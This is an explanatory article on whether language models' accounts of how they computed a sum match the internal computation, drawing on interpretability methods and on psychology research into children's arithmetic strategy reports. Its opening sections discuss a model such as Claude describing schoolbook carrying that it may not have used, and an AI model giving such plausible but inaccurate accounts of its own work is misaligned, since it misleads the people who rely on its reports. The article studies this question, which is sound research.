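# Do language models' accounts of how they computed an answer match the algorithm they used?

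## What is being compared when a model explains how it got an answer?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a vast amount of writing, which gives it abilities that nobody programmed in, such as simple arithmetic. A user can type a sum into a chat assistant and get the right answer with no working shown. If the user then asks how the assistant got the answer, it may describe the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the one, and add the tens. Anthropic's model Claude gave this explanation for 36+59.

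A *strategy report* is a statement by a person or a model of how they reached a particular answer. A model produces its answer through a definite series of calculations. Researchers have learned to trace parts of such calculations, so they can check the model's report against them. To do this, they need to be clear about exactly what they are comparing.

### From a sum to a token

Models read and produce text in *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Llama, a family of openly released models, has a single token for most two- and three-digit numbers, but GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B do not. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) therefore used only a Llama model in its arithmetic experiments. Given "10 + 50 =", Llama can output 60 as a single token. A model that splits 60 into digits outputs them one at a time, and the first digit becomes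 part of the input for the second.

Each token position in the model holds a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and a stack of *layers* updates these lists one layer after another. The layers have two main components. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes the information at a single position, while *attention* moves information between positions, in these models only from earlier positions to later ones. The list at the equals sign initially contains nothing about 10 or 50. Attention has to bring that information in from the positions of those numbers, and later layers can then work on both together. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. This run through the layers is called a *forward pass*. It produces one token, so a sentence takes one pass per token, each with all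 the text so far as its input.

The activations are the raw record of what the model did, but they come without labels. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for *features*, patterns of activity that each stand for something identifiable, such as "Texas" or "ends in 6". They did this because they believed that a single artificial neuron typically does several unrelated jobs. To find features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, they trained 30 million new units to stand in for its MLP components, with very few units active at any one position. They named units by reading the passages that activate them, so the names are human judgements. The researchers also describe their diagrams as simplified.

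*Modular Arithmetic* (2025), following earlier work, defines a *circuit* as a set of connected components that together perform a specific computation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a way to propose a circuit for a given prompt. They calculate how strongly each active feature increases or decreases each later feature's activation, discard the features and connections that hardly affect the output, and group the rest by hand. The result is a diagram of steps leading from the prompt to the answer token.

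Such a diagram is still a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the stand-in. In a small 18-layer test model, the stand-in's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of a varied set of prompts. For any single prompt, the researchers can add correction terms that make the two outputs match exactly, but two systems can produce the same output through different computations. So the researchers test the diagram with an *intervention* on the original model, changing some of its activations and checking whether the output changes as the proposed circuit predicts.

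In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The traced circuit has a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, and from "Texas" together with "capital" to "say Austin". When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it output things that were not capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on the "California" features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, it output "Sacramento". A model that had merely memorised the sentence would have no Texas step to swap. The circuit also contains a shortcut alongside the two-step path, so "it worked out the state, then the capital" describes only part of what happened.

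Many researchers use a related intervention, *activation patching*, which needs no stand-in model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, illustrate it with two prompts, "Paris is the capital of" (call it x) and "Rome is the capital of" (x′). The experimenter runs the model M on x, but at one layer ℓ and one token position t replaces the activation h(x) with the activation h(x′) from the other run. The measured effect is the distance d between the normal output and the altered one:

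effect = d( M(x), M(x; h(x) ← h(x′)) )

If the output changes from France to Italy, the patched location carried information about which city the prompt named. If the output stays the same, that location probably did not matter for this answer, although a second pathway carrying the same information could hide its role.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their tracing method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they think even those successes captured a small fraction of the mechanism. A traced circuit also applies to only one prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review with researchers from Google DeepMind and other groups, call it an "execution trace" rather than a general algorithm, because it can show how a model computes 57+39 but not directly how it computes x+y. This is less of a problem when the model is explaining one answer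 than when it makes a general claim, such as "I add numbers column by column". Supporting a general claim takes many traces, though a single trace can count against it.

### Three meanings of "how it got the answer"

Suppose a user asks for 36+59 and the model writes "30+50 is 80, 6+9 is 15, 80+15 is 95". The steps before the final number are a *chain of thought*. They are ordinary output text, but every later forward pass uses them as input, so they can help cause the answer. It takes an experiment to find out whether they did in a given case, because a model can write steps and still get its answer another way.

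Now suppose the model outputs only "95", and the user then asks how it got that. The explanation comes after the answer, so it cannot have contributed to it. The model generates each token of the explanation in a new forward pass. Attention in those passes reaches back to the positions where the model worked out the sum, so the model can access traces of the earlier computation. But it doesn't have to use them, because it can compose a good explanation from the problem, the answer and a general familiarity with textbooks. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that something like this may happen, because a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to do sums "in its head" without such guidance.

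The phrase can also refer to the internal computation, meaning whatever the layers did in the forward pass that produced the token "95". No text records this computation. What follows mainly compares it with the explanation the model gives after answering. Chains of thought raise a separate problem, because the text may be part of the process as well as a description of it.

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) makes a similar distinction for people, between *concurrent* reports, which a person gives by thinking aloud during the task, and *retrospective* reports, given afterwards. The parallel with models is imperfect. In the favourable case Ericsson and Simon describe, thinking aloud does not change the process being reported, whereas a model's written steps become input to its later computation. Their discussion of retrospective reports applies better to models. They point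 out that experimenters seldom ask what a person remembers of one particular trial. More often they ask something like "How did you do these tasks?" at the end of a session, and the person has to put together a general account from whatever comes to mind.

### Plausible reports and veridical ones

A customer asks a shopkeeper what four times 25 is. She has handled quarters for thirty years and remembers that four of them make a dollar, so she answers "100" at once. When the customer asks how she got the answer, she says that four twenties are eighty, four fives are twenty, and together they make a hundred. Her report is *plausible*, because it describes a method that would give the answer, but it is not *veridical*, because it does not describe the process she used. Her colleague might give the same explanation word for word and be right about how he did it, so the customer cannot tell from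 the wording alone whether an explanation is veridical.

Ericsson and Simon make much the same point about a person who has solved a problem and says, when asked, that she used subgoals. She could easily give that answer without consulting any memory of the solution. They give more weight to an answer that immediately names specific subgoals consistent with both the problem and other evidence about how she solved it. With school arithmetic, though, specificity proves little, because anyone who knows the method can reconstruct a specific subgoal such as "6+9 is 15" from the question. Whether to believe the answer therefore depends mostly on the other evidence. Li and colleagues similarly say that language models' explanations are often plausible but may bear no relationship to the computation behind the decision.

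Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, divide inaccuracies in verbal reports into errors of omission, where the report leaves out something that happened, and errors of commission, where it includes something that did not. They regard errors of commission as usually more serious. That ranking suits models well. Any explanation short enough to read omits nearly everything in a forward pass, so omission alone can hardly count as failure. A model makes an error of commission if it reports carrying a one when no part of the circuit did so.

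A report can also go wrong by disturbing what it describes. Russo and colleagues call a report *reactive* if giving it changes the process, even if it only slows it down. They tested this on 24 students, who thought aloud during some tasks and worked silently on others. Thinking aloud lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points when the students added three three-digit numbers in their heads, which requires holding partial results in memory. It raised accuracy by 20 points when they chose between two simple gambles, and made no reliable difference when they solved anagrams. The direction of the effect was hard to predict, and the researchers concluded that each use of verbal reports needs its own empirical check. Such checks matter for research on how people learn mathematics, where verbal reports are a common source of data. Jay (2012) notes in *First- and second-order reactivity to verbal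 protocols* that these studies often observe the same kind of problem-solving several times over a short period. A question about one problem could then also affect how the learner tackles the next.

The risk that asking a model for an explanation will change its computation depends on when the question comes. A question asked after the answer cannot affect that answer, because the forward pass that produced it is finished and earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones. The question may well affect the next sum in the same conversation, because the model's description of carrying is now part of the input. Asking the model to explain before it answers gives it a different task.

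### Why children's arithmetic is a useful guide

Every sound method of addition gives the same result, so a researcher can't tell from the answer alone which method a child used. Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, gives the example of a child who solves 3+6 by thinking "6, 7, 8, 9". This is the *min strategy*, counting up from the larger number by the smaller one. Another child might count from one to nine, and a third might recall nine from memory, which psychologists call *retrieval*. Larger sums allow even more strategies. Lemaire and Brun, in *Age-Related Changes in Children’s Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, found third and fifth graders using nine strategies on problems such as 34+68. A researcher can ask the child which strategy they used, but may then wonder whether to believe the reply.

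This research is more than a loose analogy because the child's reply could be tested. Counting takes time, so if a child uses the min strategy, solution times should rise with the smaller number, since 9+1 needs one count and 6+3 needs three. The pattern of times that a strategy predicts across problems is its *latency signature*, and Siegler compared children's reports with it. The comparison works best with *trial-by-trial reports*, collected after each problem, because the same child may solve one sum by counting and the next from memory. Researchers can test for reactivity in the same setting by leaving some children unquestioned. Robinson (2001) did this in *The validity of verbal reports in children's subtraction*, placing pupils in Grades 1, 3 and 5 in a no-report, a retrospective-report or a concurrent-report condition.

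Not all of this transfers to language models. A forward pass goes through the same layers for 2+3 as for 36+59, so the time a model takes to produce a single token gives no obvious sign of how it computed the answer. In another respect, models are much easier to study than people. Russo and colleagues observed that the ideal check on a verbal report would be a perfectly valid and detailed measure of the underlying process, and that no such measure exists for people. A circuit confirmed by intervention is not perfect either, but it comes much closer to that ideal than response times do.

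The tests developed for children can be adapted to models. Does a model's report on a particular sum match the circuit that produced the answer, and does asking for the report change how the model does the next sum? If the model uses different methods for different sums, do its reports differ accordingly? If further training changes the method, does the report change too, or does the model go on describing the same schoolbook procedure? This last question matters because a report can be right by luck. A model that always describes carrying will be right whenever it happens to carry. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) therefore reserves the word "introspection" for self-reports that are both accurate and causally tied to the behaviour they describe. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) calls the causal condition "grounding", meaning that changing the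 internal property would change the report. It adds that the influence must stay internal, which rules out a model that infers its own state by reading back its earlier output. Since anyone else could have read the same output, a further test is whether a model's account of its arithmetic ever contains anything that an outsider with the same problem and answer could not have guessed.

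## How did researchers come to trust children's reports of how they add?

The first psychologists to model how young children add relied only on solution times, and for about fifteen years those times seemed to show that first graders used a single method for small sums. Researchers came to trust children's reports when the reports contradicted the single-method model and then predicted solution times better than the model had.

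### What solution times seemed to show

Suppes and Groen (1967), in *Some Counting Models for First Grade Performance Data on Simple Addition Facts*, pictured a child as having a counter that can do only two things: jump straight to a number, or go up by one. If the jump takes a time α and each step up takes a time β, a sum that needs x steps takes a total time of

T = α + βx

A child could use such a counter in five ways, which need different numbers of steps:

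| How the child counts | Steps for 3+6 | Steps for 6+3 | Steps for 8+1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From zero, through both numbers | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| On from the first number | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| On from the second number | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| On from the smaller number | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| On from the larger number (the min strategy) | 3 | 3 | 1 |

With the min strategy, x is always the smaller of the two numbers being added (the addends). A graph of solution time against the smaller addend should therefore be a straight line whose slope, β, is the time a child needs for one count.

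Suppes and Groen timed 30 first graders on 21 sums with totals up to five. The min strategy fitted the times best, at about 0.7 seconds per count, although teachers had apparently not taught it. The researchers noted that different children might use different methods, and that a child who looked answers up in a mental table could produce exactly the same times if some entries took longer to reach.

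In his dissertation, *An Investigation of Some Counting Algorithms for Simple Addition Problems*, Groen (1967) fitted the five models to each child separately to look for differences between children. He gave 37 first graders 55 sums with totals up to nine, once a day for five days, and discarded the first day's times. The min model fitted best for 20 of the children. One child's times looked more like counting through both numbers, and none of the models fitted the other 16.

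Even among the 20, some sums were too fast for counting, most clearly the ties 1+1, 2+2, 3+3 and 4+4. Groen supposed that the children had memorised these, and set x to zero for them. The model then accounted for 76% of the variance in the group's average times, meaning the differences in time between one sum and another, up from 57%. The fitted line, in seconds, was

T = 2.51 + 0.41x

For 3+6, x is 3, so the predicted time is 2.51 + 3 × 0.41, or 3.74 seconds. For 8+1, it is 2.92 seconds. The children answered by pressing numbered buttons, and both answers are 9, so the time needed to find the button cannot explain the difference.

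Groen and Parkman's 1972 paper made the min model famous. *On the problem-size effect in small additions* (Barrouillet and Thevenot, 2013) reports that first graders' times in that study rose by 410 milliseconds for each unit of the smaller addend, and that ties were fast. These results match Groen's dissertation so closely that the two may well describe the same children, so it would be rash to count them as independent confirmations.

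Groen and Parkman also looked at adults, whose times rose by only 20 milliseconds per unit, which is implausibly fast for counting. They suggested that adults nearly always retrieve the answer and count only on the 5% or so of trials where retrieval fails. That would account for the 20 milliseconds, since 5% of 410 milliseconds is about 20. Average times can therefore rise in a straight line with the smaller addend even when people count on only one trial in twenty. The same could be true of children, so a good fit to their average times did not show that they always counted.

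### Sorting the trials by report

In *The perils of averaging data over strategies* (1987), Siegler timed young children on simple additions and used their reports of how they solved each one. When he averaged the times across all trials, as earlier researchers had done, he got the familiar straight line. On that evidence alone, he would have concluded that the children consistently used the min strategy.

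The children, however, reported five strategies between them, and most reported at least three. They said they had used the min strategy on only 36% of trials.

So either the children misdescribed what they did on most trials, or the average times were misleading. Siegler tested this by grouping the solution times by the strategy the child reported on each trial. On trials where children reported the min strategy, the min model explained 86% of the variance in solution times, more than in any earlier study or in his own data as a whole. On trials where they reported something else, it never explained as much as 40%, and other predictors did better.

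The averages could fit the min strategy cleanly even though children used some other method on nearly two thirds of the trials. Suppose children use the min strategy on 36% of trials, taking 1.1 seconds per count, and their times on the remaining trials don't depend on the smaller addend. The average time then rises by 0.36 × 1.1, or about 0.4 seconds, for each unit added to the smaller addend, just as it would if children always used the min strategy and took 0.4 seconds per count. Real data are messier, because children choose different strategies for different sums, but the example shows that averages can mislead researchers about both the method and the speed.

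Siegler's procedure works as a general test of strategy reports. The researcher collects a report on every trial and groups the trials by the strategy reported. Each strategy predicts a pattern in some measure that the report could not have influenced, such as solution time, which is recorded before the person is asked about their strategy. If the reports are mostly accurate, the predicted pattern should be strong on trials where people reported that strategy and weak or absent on the others. This difference matters as much as the strong fit, because if the min model had also explained 86% of the variance on trials where children said they remembered the answer, their reports would have added no information to the times. The measure can be something other than time, so the same test could work for language models.

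On Siegler's "min" trials, children's times rose step by step with the smaller addend. This pattern would not arise just from a child inferring that she must have counted because a sum took her four seconds. That kind of guess would only separate slow trials from fast ones.

A more serious limitation is that the test assesses reports as a group. If one "min" report in ten were false, the fit would probably still be good, and the times could not be used to identify the false report. Researchers who closely watched children learning the min strategy caught some of them misdescribing how they had just counted a sum aloud.

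### Why one child uses several methods

A child may say she counted to solve 3+5 but "just knew" 2+1. Siegler and Shrager's 1984 computer simulation of how children choose a strategy offers a better explanation for this difference than confusion. Siegler described a more general version in 1988.

The simulation stores associations of varying strength between each problem and possible answers, including wrong ones. For 2+1 the distribution of strengths is *peaked*: the answer 3 has a strength of 0.80 out of a total of 1.00. For 3+5 it is *flat*, with the strength spread over several answers, none of them dominant. When the simulation tries retrieval, it picks each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total strength, so for 2+1 it picks 3 on 80% of attempts.

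Before the simulation states an answer, it compares the answer's strength with a threshold called the *confidence criterion*. If the threshold were 0.5, for example, the simulation would state 3 as the answer to 2+1, but any answer it picked for 3+5 would probably be too weak. When an answer is too weak, the simulation chooses a strategy again, and it may choose a *backup strategy* such as counting from one or the min strategy. Its choice depends on how fast and accurate each strategy has been so far, both on that problem and in general.

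Each time the simulation produces an answer, right or wrong, it strengthens the association between that answer and the problem. Accurate counting therefore builds a peak at the correct answer, which eventually makes counting unnecessary. Sums that are easy to miscount keep a flatter distribution for longer.

Siegler's simulation also learns that a strategy can suit one sum better than another. For 9+1, the min strategy takes one count, while counting from one takes ten. For 5+5, it takes half as many counts as counting from one, but young children find it harder to count on from an arbitrary number than to start from one. Kindergartners and first graders do use the min strategy more on 9+1 and count from one more on 5+5. Siegler built the simulation to explain children's behaviour, so its match with that behaviour is weaker evidence for their reports than the sorted times are. But the simulation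 does give us reason to expect a competent child to use a mixture of strategies.

According to the same theory, an error may not show which method produced it. Children who work out 8×4 by adding fours may add one too few or one too many and get 28 or 36, or make a small slip and get 33. Siegler noted that children make the same types of error when they retrieve answers, as do adults under time pressure. The theory attributes this to associations left by earlier wrong answers. Someone who answers 36 may therefore be remembering it, even though the mistake looks like one made by repeated addition.

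### Checks other than solution time

The simplest way to check children's reports is to watch them add. A child who counts on her fingers or moves her lips is using a backup strategy, whatever she says afterwards. Macmillan's textbook figure *Young children’s strategy choices in (a) addition, (b) subtraction, and (c) multiplication* presents Siegler's data, in which visible strategies become more common as problems get harder. Four- and five-year-olds usually retrieved the answer to 2+2 but usually counted in some visible way for 4+3. This pattern agrees with the strategy-choice model and doesn't rely on what children say.

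Some researchers check children's reports against their visible behavior. Barrouillet, Mignon and Thevenot (2008), in *Strategies in subtraction problem solving in children*, gave third graders 40 subtractions each. After every answer, the children were shown a picture of a character thinking, as a prompt to explain how they had solved the problem. The experimenter accepted "I knew that" as retrieval from memory only if the child had not counted on their fingers, whispered or moved their lips. This check can overturn a child's claim to have remembered the answer, but it can't rule out a claim to have counted, since a child who sits still may have counted silently.

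Researchers can run a more demanding check by interfering with one strategy and leaving the others alone. Counting requires a person to keep track of a running total, so a second task that occupies working memory should disrupt counting more than retrieval. Hecht, in *Counting on working memory in simple arithmetic when counting is used*, had undergraduates verify sums such as "4+3=8" while doing a second task of this kind. The second task affected how well they carried out a strategy only when they were using min counting. This is good evidence that the trials classified as counting involve a different process from the others, because it does not depend on a correlation in undisturbed performance.

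Brain recordings also agree with children's reports, though this evidence is indirect. Brunner, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Oscillatory electroencephalographic patterns of arithmetic problem solving in fourth graders*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 31 children as they solved 40 subtractions and 40 multiplications. After each problem, the child said whether they had retrieved the answer from memory or used a procedure, or that they didn't know which. The researchers measured how much the power of slow brain rhythms changed from a rest period just before each problem. Theta power (3 to 6 cycles per second) rose more over the left side of the head when children reported retrieval, and alpha power (8 to 13 cycles per second) fell more when they reported using a procedure. Studies of adults had found similar differences.

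However, Brunner and colleagues kept only the small problems that children said they had retrieved and the large ones for which they reported a procedure. Report and problem size therefore matched on every trial they kept, so the recordings cannot show whether the children's reports carried any information beyond the size of the numbers. A stronger study would compare trials on the same problem, where children sometimes reported retrieving the answer and sometimes reported working it out. Siegler's data come closer to this, because the min model made different predictions for different sums within each group of reports.

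### Can anyone check "I just knew it"?

Adults who say they remember the answer to 3+2 have turned out to be harder to check than children who say they count. If a child uses min counting, the solution times should follow a specific pattern. Retrieval mostly predicts a quick answer, which many other processes could also produce.

Barrouillet and Thevenot analysed how long 91 university students took to solve the 16 sums with both numbers between 1 and 4, which psychologists generally assumed adults recall from memory. Each student solved every sum six times. Solution times still rose steadily with the size of both numbers. The average was 676 milliseconds for 1+2, 695 for 1+3 and 731 for 1+4. Ties were again an exception, and 4+4 took only 642 milliseconds on average.

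The researchers argued that adults may solve even these sums with a fast, compressed form of counting, moving along something like a mental number line. If so, people who say they just knew the answer are describing how it felt and leaving out a process too quick to notice. Chen and Campbell (2018) replied that the data contradict some of the counting theory's predictions, and that an established model of memory retrieval also predicts the critical results.

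The two sides of the dispute explain the same rising response times differently, a problem Suppes and Groen foresaw when they compared counting with looking answers up in a table. The dispute only slightly weakens the case for trusting children's reports of slow, deliberate counting. But the accuracy of those reports doesn't show that children can also report accurately on answers that arrive in under a second.

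### Does the way of asking matter?

These tests would be of little use if asking for reports changed how children did the sums. That was a concern because thinking aloud had made the students in Russo and colleagues' study less accurate at mental addition. In Robinson's study of subtraction, third graders who explained each answer afterwards took no more or less time than those who were not questioned. Barrouillet and colleagues took this as a sign that reporting afterwards doesn't affect which strategy children choose at that age. The result is reassuring, but children could in principle switch between two methods that take about equally long without changing the average time.

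The same researchers point out that studies disagree on how often children report retrieval. Robinson's fifth graders reported it on at most 37% of very simple subtractions, while Siegler had found 58% among five- and six-year-olds, also on small problems. Older children should, if anything, remember more answers, so some of the gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the problems, asked the question or scored the replies. The percentages in such studies are therefore less trustworthy than the differences between groups of trials within a single study.

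When people describe their methods freely, they may also over-report ones that stand out and under-report fast ones, as Caviola, Mammarella and colleagues (2018) warn in *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*. They ran two experiments, each with about 160 third and fifth graders. Children in the first described their method in their own words, and those in the second picked it from a list based on the first group's answers. The results were broadly the same in both, with younger children counting more and older ones more often retrieving answers or splitting numbers into tens and ones. So the pattern does not depend on children finding the right words, but it could still contain errors because both experiments relied on the children's own view of what they did.

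Siegler and Lemaire's *choice/no-choice method*, introduced in 1997, relies less on people's reports of their strategies. In the choice condition, people solve each problem with whichever of two or three permitted strategies they prefer. There is also a no-choice condition for each strategy, in which people have to use that strategy on every problem.

The choice/no-choice method is mainly meant to measure how good each strategy is. When people choose freely, they tend to use a strategy where it works well, so the min strategy will look very fast if children save it for sums like 9+1. Making them use it on 5+5 as well gives a fairer estimate, and comparing the conditions then shows whether their free choices were sensible. *Strengths and Weaknesses of the Choice/No-Choice Method in Research on Strategy Use* describes the aim as unbiased estimates of performance.

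The method can also help check reports. In no-choice trials, the experimenter dictates the strategy, so a researcher can compare how long people take on those trials with how long they take when they choose freely and report using the same strategy. This works only if people obey the instruction, and it is hard to stop someone from remembering an answer they already know. Another drawback, which Caviola and colleagues mention, is that the short list of permitted strategies may leave out the one a person would have found best.

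### Two-digit sums

Most of this evidence concerns sums of single digits. The addition that Claude explained, 36+59, is of a kind that gives children more options and researchers less to go on. Lemaire and Brun asked 66 French third and fifth graders "how did you solve the problem?" after each of 96 two-digit additions. The nine strategies the children reported would handle 34+68 like this:

| Strategy | Working for 34+68 |
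|---|---|
| Round the first number down | (30 + 68) + 4 |
| Round the second number down | (34 + 60) + 8 |
| Round both down | (30 + 60) + (4 + 8) |
| Add by columns, ones first | (4 + 8) + (30 + 60) |
| Round the first number up | (40 + 68) − 6 |
| Round the second number up | (34 + 70) − 2 |
| Round both up | (40 + 70) − 6 − 2 |
| Move units from one number to the other | 32 + 70 |
| Retrieve the answer | 102 |

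Third graders reported adding by columns on 83% of problems, and 11 of the 33 reported using only one strategy. Fifth graders reported adding by columns on only 46% of problems, and rounded both numbers down on 31%. French schools teach the column method in first and second grade, so Lemaire and Brun suggest that the younger children relied on what they had recently learned.

That is plausible, but we can't tell from the study how much of the 83% reflects what the children did and how much reflects what they had learned to say. The children's descriptions were clear enough that two coders agreed on 98% of a sample, but that agreement doesn't show that the descriptions were accurate. The problem also stayed on the screen while the child explained, so a child could have worked out a textbook explanation on the spot.

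Solution times help less here than with small sums. Adding by columns and rounding both numbers down involve the same two additions in a different order, so there is no obvious reason for their total times to differ. Children who reported using columns took about 16 seconds on the harder problems and 11 on the easier ones, but almost any method would be slower on sums that pass 100. To tell the two methods apart, a researcher would need to find out which part of the answer the child worked out first.

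## When do people report a method they did not use?

Sorting solution times by reported strategy shows that children's reports are mostly right, but identifying the wrong ones requires separate evidence of what a person did on a single problem. Such evidence has revealed false reports by children who had only just changed their method. Some psychologists think adults who answer in under a second also give false reports.

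### Watching a new method arrive

In a *microgenetic design*, researchers observe learners closely while their method is changing. Siegler and Crowley's *The microgenetic method* (1991) describes three parts: researchers follow individual children through the whole period of change, observe them often relative to the speed of the change, and analyse every trial to infer the process behind it. A study that tests children at five and again at six may show that they have started using the min strategy, but it cannot show on which sum a child first used it or what the child said about it at the time.

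Siegler and Jenkins used this design to observe children discovering the min strategy, and published the results in 1989 as *How Children Discover New Strategies*. They chose 4- and 5-year-olds who could add but showed no sign of knowing the min strategy. The children solved seven problems a session for about 30 sessions. A video camera recorded what the children did and said as they worked, and after each problem the experimenter asked how they had solved it. The researchers used both the recording and the reply to classify each trial, so they could overrule a mistaken reply.

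At first the children mostly recalled an answer or used the *sum strategy*. For 3+5, they would put up three fingers, then five more, and count all eight. Most children moved on to a shorter version, counting from one to eight only once, and soon afterwards to the *min strategy*, counting up from five ("6, 7, 8"). In Siegler's 1988 account, written while the study was still running, seven of the nine children had discovered the min strategy, some within five sessions and others only after about 25.

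Some children knew they had found a new and better way to add, but others did not. Some of the others said they had counted from one, although they had audibly started at the larger number.

What the child counted aloud contradicts her report, so researchers don't have to infer the mismatch from solution times. These children had been adding by counting from one for weeks, so they may have described their usual method instead of the count they had just done. A 5-year-old who says "I counted from one" may also mean only "I counted", or may think the question is about how she adds in general. The observation alone can't rule that out.

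The children may have misreported their method because they changed it without getting stuck, and so had no particular reason to notice the change. This is a guess, but the discoveries often followed correct answers on easy problems, and Jones and VanLehn found that their computer model of the same change sometimes had to learn without first reaching an impasse.

The children rarely used the min strategy until the researchers introduced sums such as 2+23, which a young child can hardly solve by counting from one. Within two sessions, the strategy's share of trials involving any counting rose from 15% to 65%. Siegler and Araya (2005, in Kail's *Advances in Child Development and Behavior*) reported that children who had not already found the strategy tended to give up on these sums, although Siegler's early account had also credited the sums with prompting new discoveries.

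Children can also recognise a good method before they use it. Siegler and Crowley asked 5-year-olds to judge how smart a puppet was when it added in different ways. Children who did not yet use the min strategy rated it much higher than an invalid method in which the puppet counted the first number twice, and slightly higher than the sum strategy they used themselves. A child's ability to describe or approve of a method is therefore weak evidence that she used it.

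### Answers too fast for the method reported

Siegler and Jenkins could hear the children counting. Silent methods are harder to identify, because the time a child takes on one problem usually fits several methods. Siegler and Stern avoided this problem in 1998 by using problems of the form A+B−B, such as 18+16−16. A child can add 16 and then subtract it, or notice that the two operations cancel out and say "18" at once. This *shortcut* is so much faster that a single solution time can show that a child used it.

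The researchers first gave 39 German second graders ten of these problems and ten ordinary ones of the form A+B−C (Siegler, 2006, *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*). Eight children already used the shortcut. The other 31 took part in seven more sessions, one a week.

The researchers randomly split these children into two groups. In sessions 2, 3, 4 and 6, the *blocked* group solved 20 A+B−B problems, while the *mixed* group solved ten of them and ten ordinary problems. In sessions 5 and 7, both groups solved ten of each. Session 8 introduced similar-looking problems. The shortcut works for some, such as A−B+B, but not for others, such as A+B+B.

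After each problem the child explained how they had solved it. The researchers compared the explanation with the solution time and with any calculation they could see or hear, and sorted the trials into five patterns:

| Pattern | Solution time | What the child did and said |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 8 seconds or more | Added and subtracted all three numbers, and said so |
| Negation | No fixed limit | Added A and B, often on fingers, then answered A without counting back down |
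| Computation/shortcut | More than 4 seconds | Reported using the shortcut |
| Unconscious shortcut | 4 seconds or less | Showed no sign of calculating, but claimed to have calculated |
| Shortcut | 4 seconds or less | Showed no sign of calculating, and reported none |

Four seconds is a reasonable cut-off because only 8% of times fell between 4 and 8 seconds, with the rest split roughly equally between shorter and longer times. Second graders need about a second for each count, so they could hardly count up 16 and back down in four seconds. The researchers also saw or heard calculation on 80% of the trials they classed as computation and on none of those they classed as the shortcut. The absence of visible calculation on shortcut trials adds little evidence, because Siegler's 2006 definition of the shortcut already excludes it.

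Before they ever reported using the shortcut, almost 90% of the children used it while claiming to have calculated the answer. Solution times averaged 12 seconds on the three trials before a child first did this and 2.7 seconds on the trial itself.

The definition guarantees part of that drop, since a slower trial could not have qualified. But the answers that followed were mostly fast too, which suggests the first fast answer was not a fluke. Times on later shortcut trials stayed between two and three seconds and did not change when the children began to report the shortcut. The children had therefore been using the shortcut for a few trials before they reported it.

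These false reports were rare overall but clustered just before children first reported using the shortcut. In the blocked group, children used the shortcut without acknowledging it on 9% of all trials, but on 80% of the three trials just before they first reported it. In the mixed group, the overall figure was 3%. A researcher who looked only at averages over the eight weeks could easily have dismissed these reports as noise and missed their predictable timing.

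On each of the first four trials of the next session, a week later, fewer than 35% of the blocked group used the shortcut. As before, most children who then rediscovered it used it without acknowledging it just before they began to report it.

Siegler and Stern had predicted this order. Their *unconscious activation hypothesis* is that practice gradually makes a strategy more active, so that people first use it without being able to report it and later do both. The hypothesis also correctly predicted that the blocked group, which had more relevant practice, would find the shortcut sooner and take fewer trials to start reporting it.

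A lack of words does not explain why the children said they had calculated, since *Unconscious Insights* reports that 80% of them described the shortcut within five trials of first using it. Siegler and Araya argue against embarrassment on the same grounds, since a child who thought the shortcut was cheating would presumably have kept hiding it. That argument is less convincing, because a child might need a few trials to feel sure that the shortcut works and that nobody minds. They define "unconscious" simply as being unable to put the strategy into words, and they acknowledge that this definition has limits. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that the reports were inaccurate than that the children were unaware of what they had done.

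Children also made a milder mistake in the opposite direction. On 3% of trials in the blocked group and 9% in the mixed group, they reported the shortcut but took more than four seconds. They had usually started to add A and B, stopped, and answered "A", but they left the unfinished addition out of their reports.

### Five patterns, two procedures

Siegler and Araya built a computer simulation, SCADS*, to reproduce these results. Like Siegler's earlier simulations, it chooses among strategies according to how fast and accurate they have been. It can also interrupt one strategy to start another, and it has a rule for when it can report a strategy:

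n × t > θ

Here n is the number of times the simulation has used the strategy, t is the time the strategy takes, and θ is a threshold that varies at random from trial to trial. In Siegler's 2006 paper, t is the strategy's average duration, while in the 2005 chapter it is the duration of the strategy's longest operation. In both versions, quick strategies need more uses before the simulation can report them.

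Suppose the threshold is 10. Computation takes 12 seconds, so the simulation can report using it after one use. The shortcut takes about 2.5 seconds, so the product is 2.5 after the first use and passes 10 only after the fifth. For the first four uses, the simulation answers quickly but cannot report that it used the shortcut.

SCADS* begins by working from left to right. With practice, calculation takes up less of its limited capacity, and it can use the rest to interrupt itself. It has the most spare capacity near the end of a calculation, so the first interruptions come after it has added A and B. It then detects that the last two numbers are equal and answers A, which looks like negation. Later it interrupts itself during the addition, which produces the computation/shortcut pattern. Eventually it uses the shortcut, comparing the last two numbers before calculating anything. At first,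 it usually cannot report that it used the shortcut.

The five patterns therefore come from only two procedures, computation and the shortcut. Negation and computation/shortcut are both computation, interrupted at different points. The conscious and unconscious shortcuts are the same procedure, above the reporting threshold in the first case and below it in the second.

Siegler and Araya ran the simulation 50 times, varying its settings to represent different children. The simulation used the unconscious shortcut at some point in 81% of runs, while 93% of children did. In the three trials before first reporting the shortcut, the simulation used it almost 60% of the time, compared with 80% for children. In 30% of runs with blocked problems, the simulation could report the shortcut from the first use. Siegler and Araya suspect that they let the threshold vary too much.

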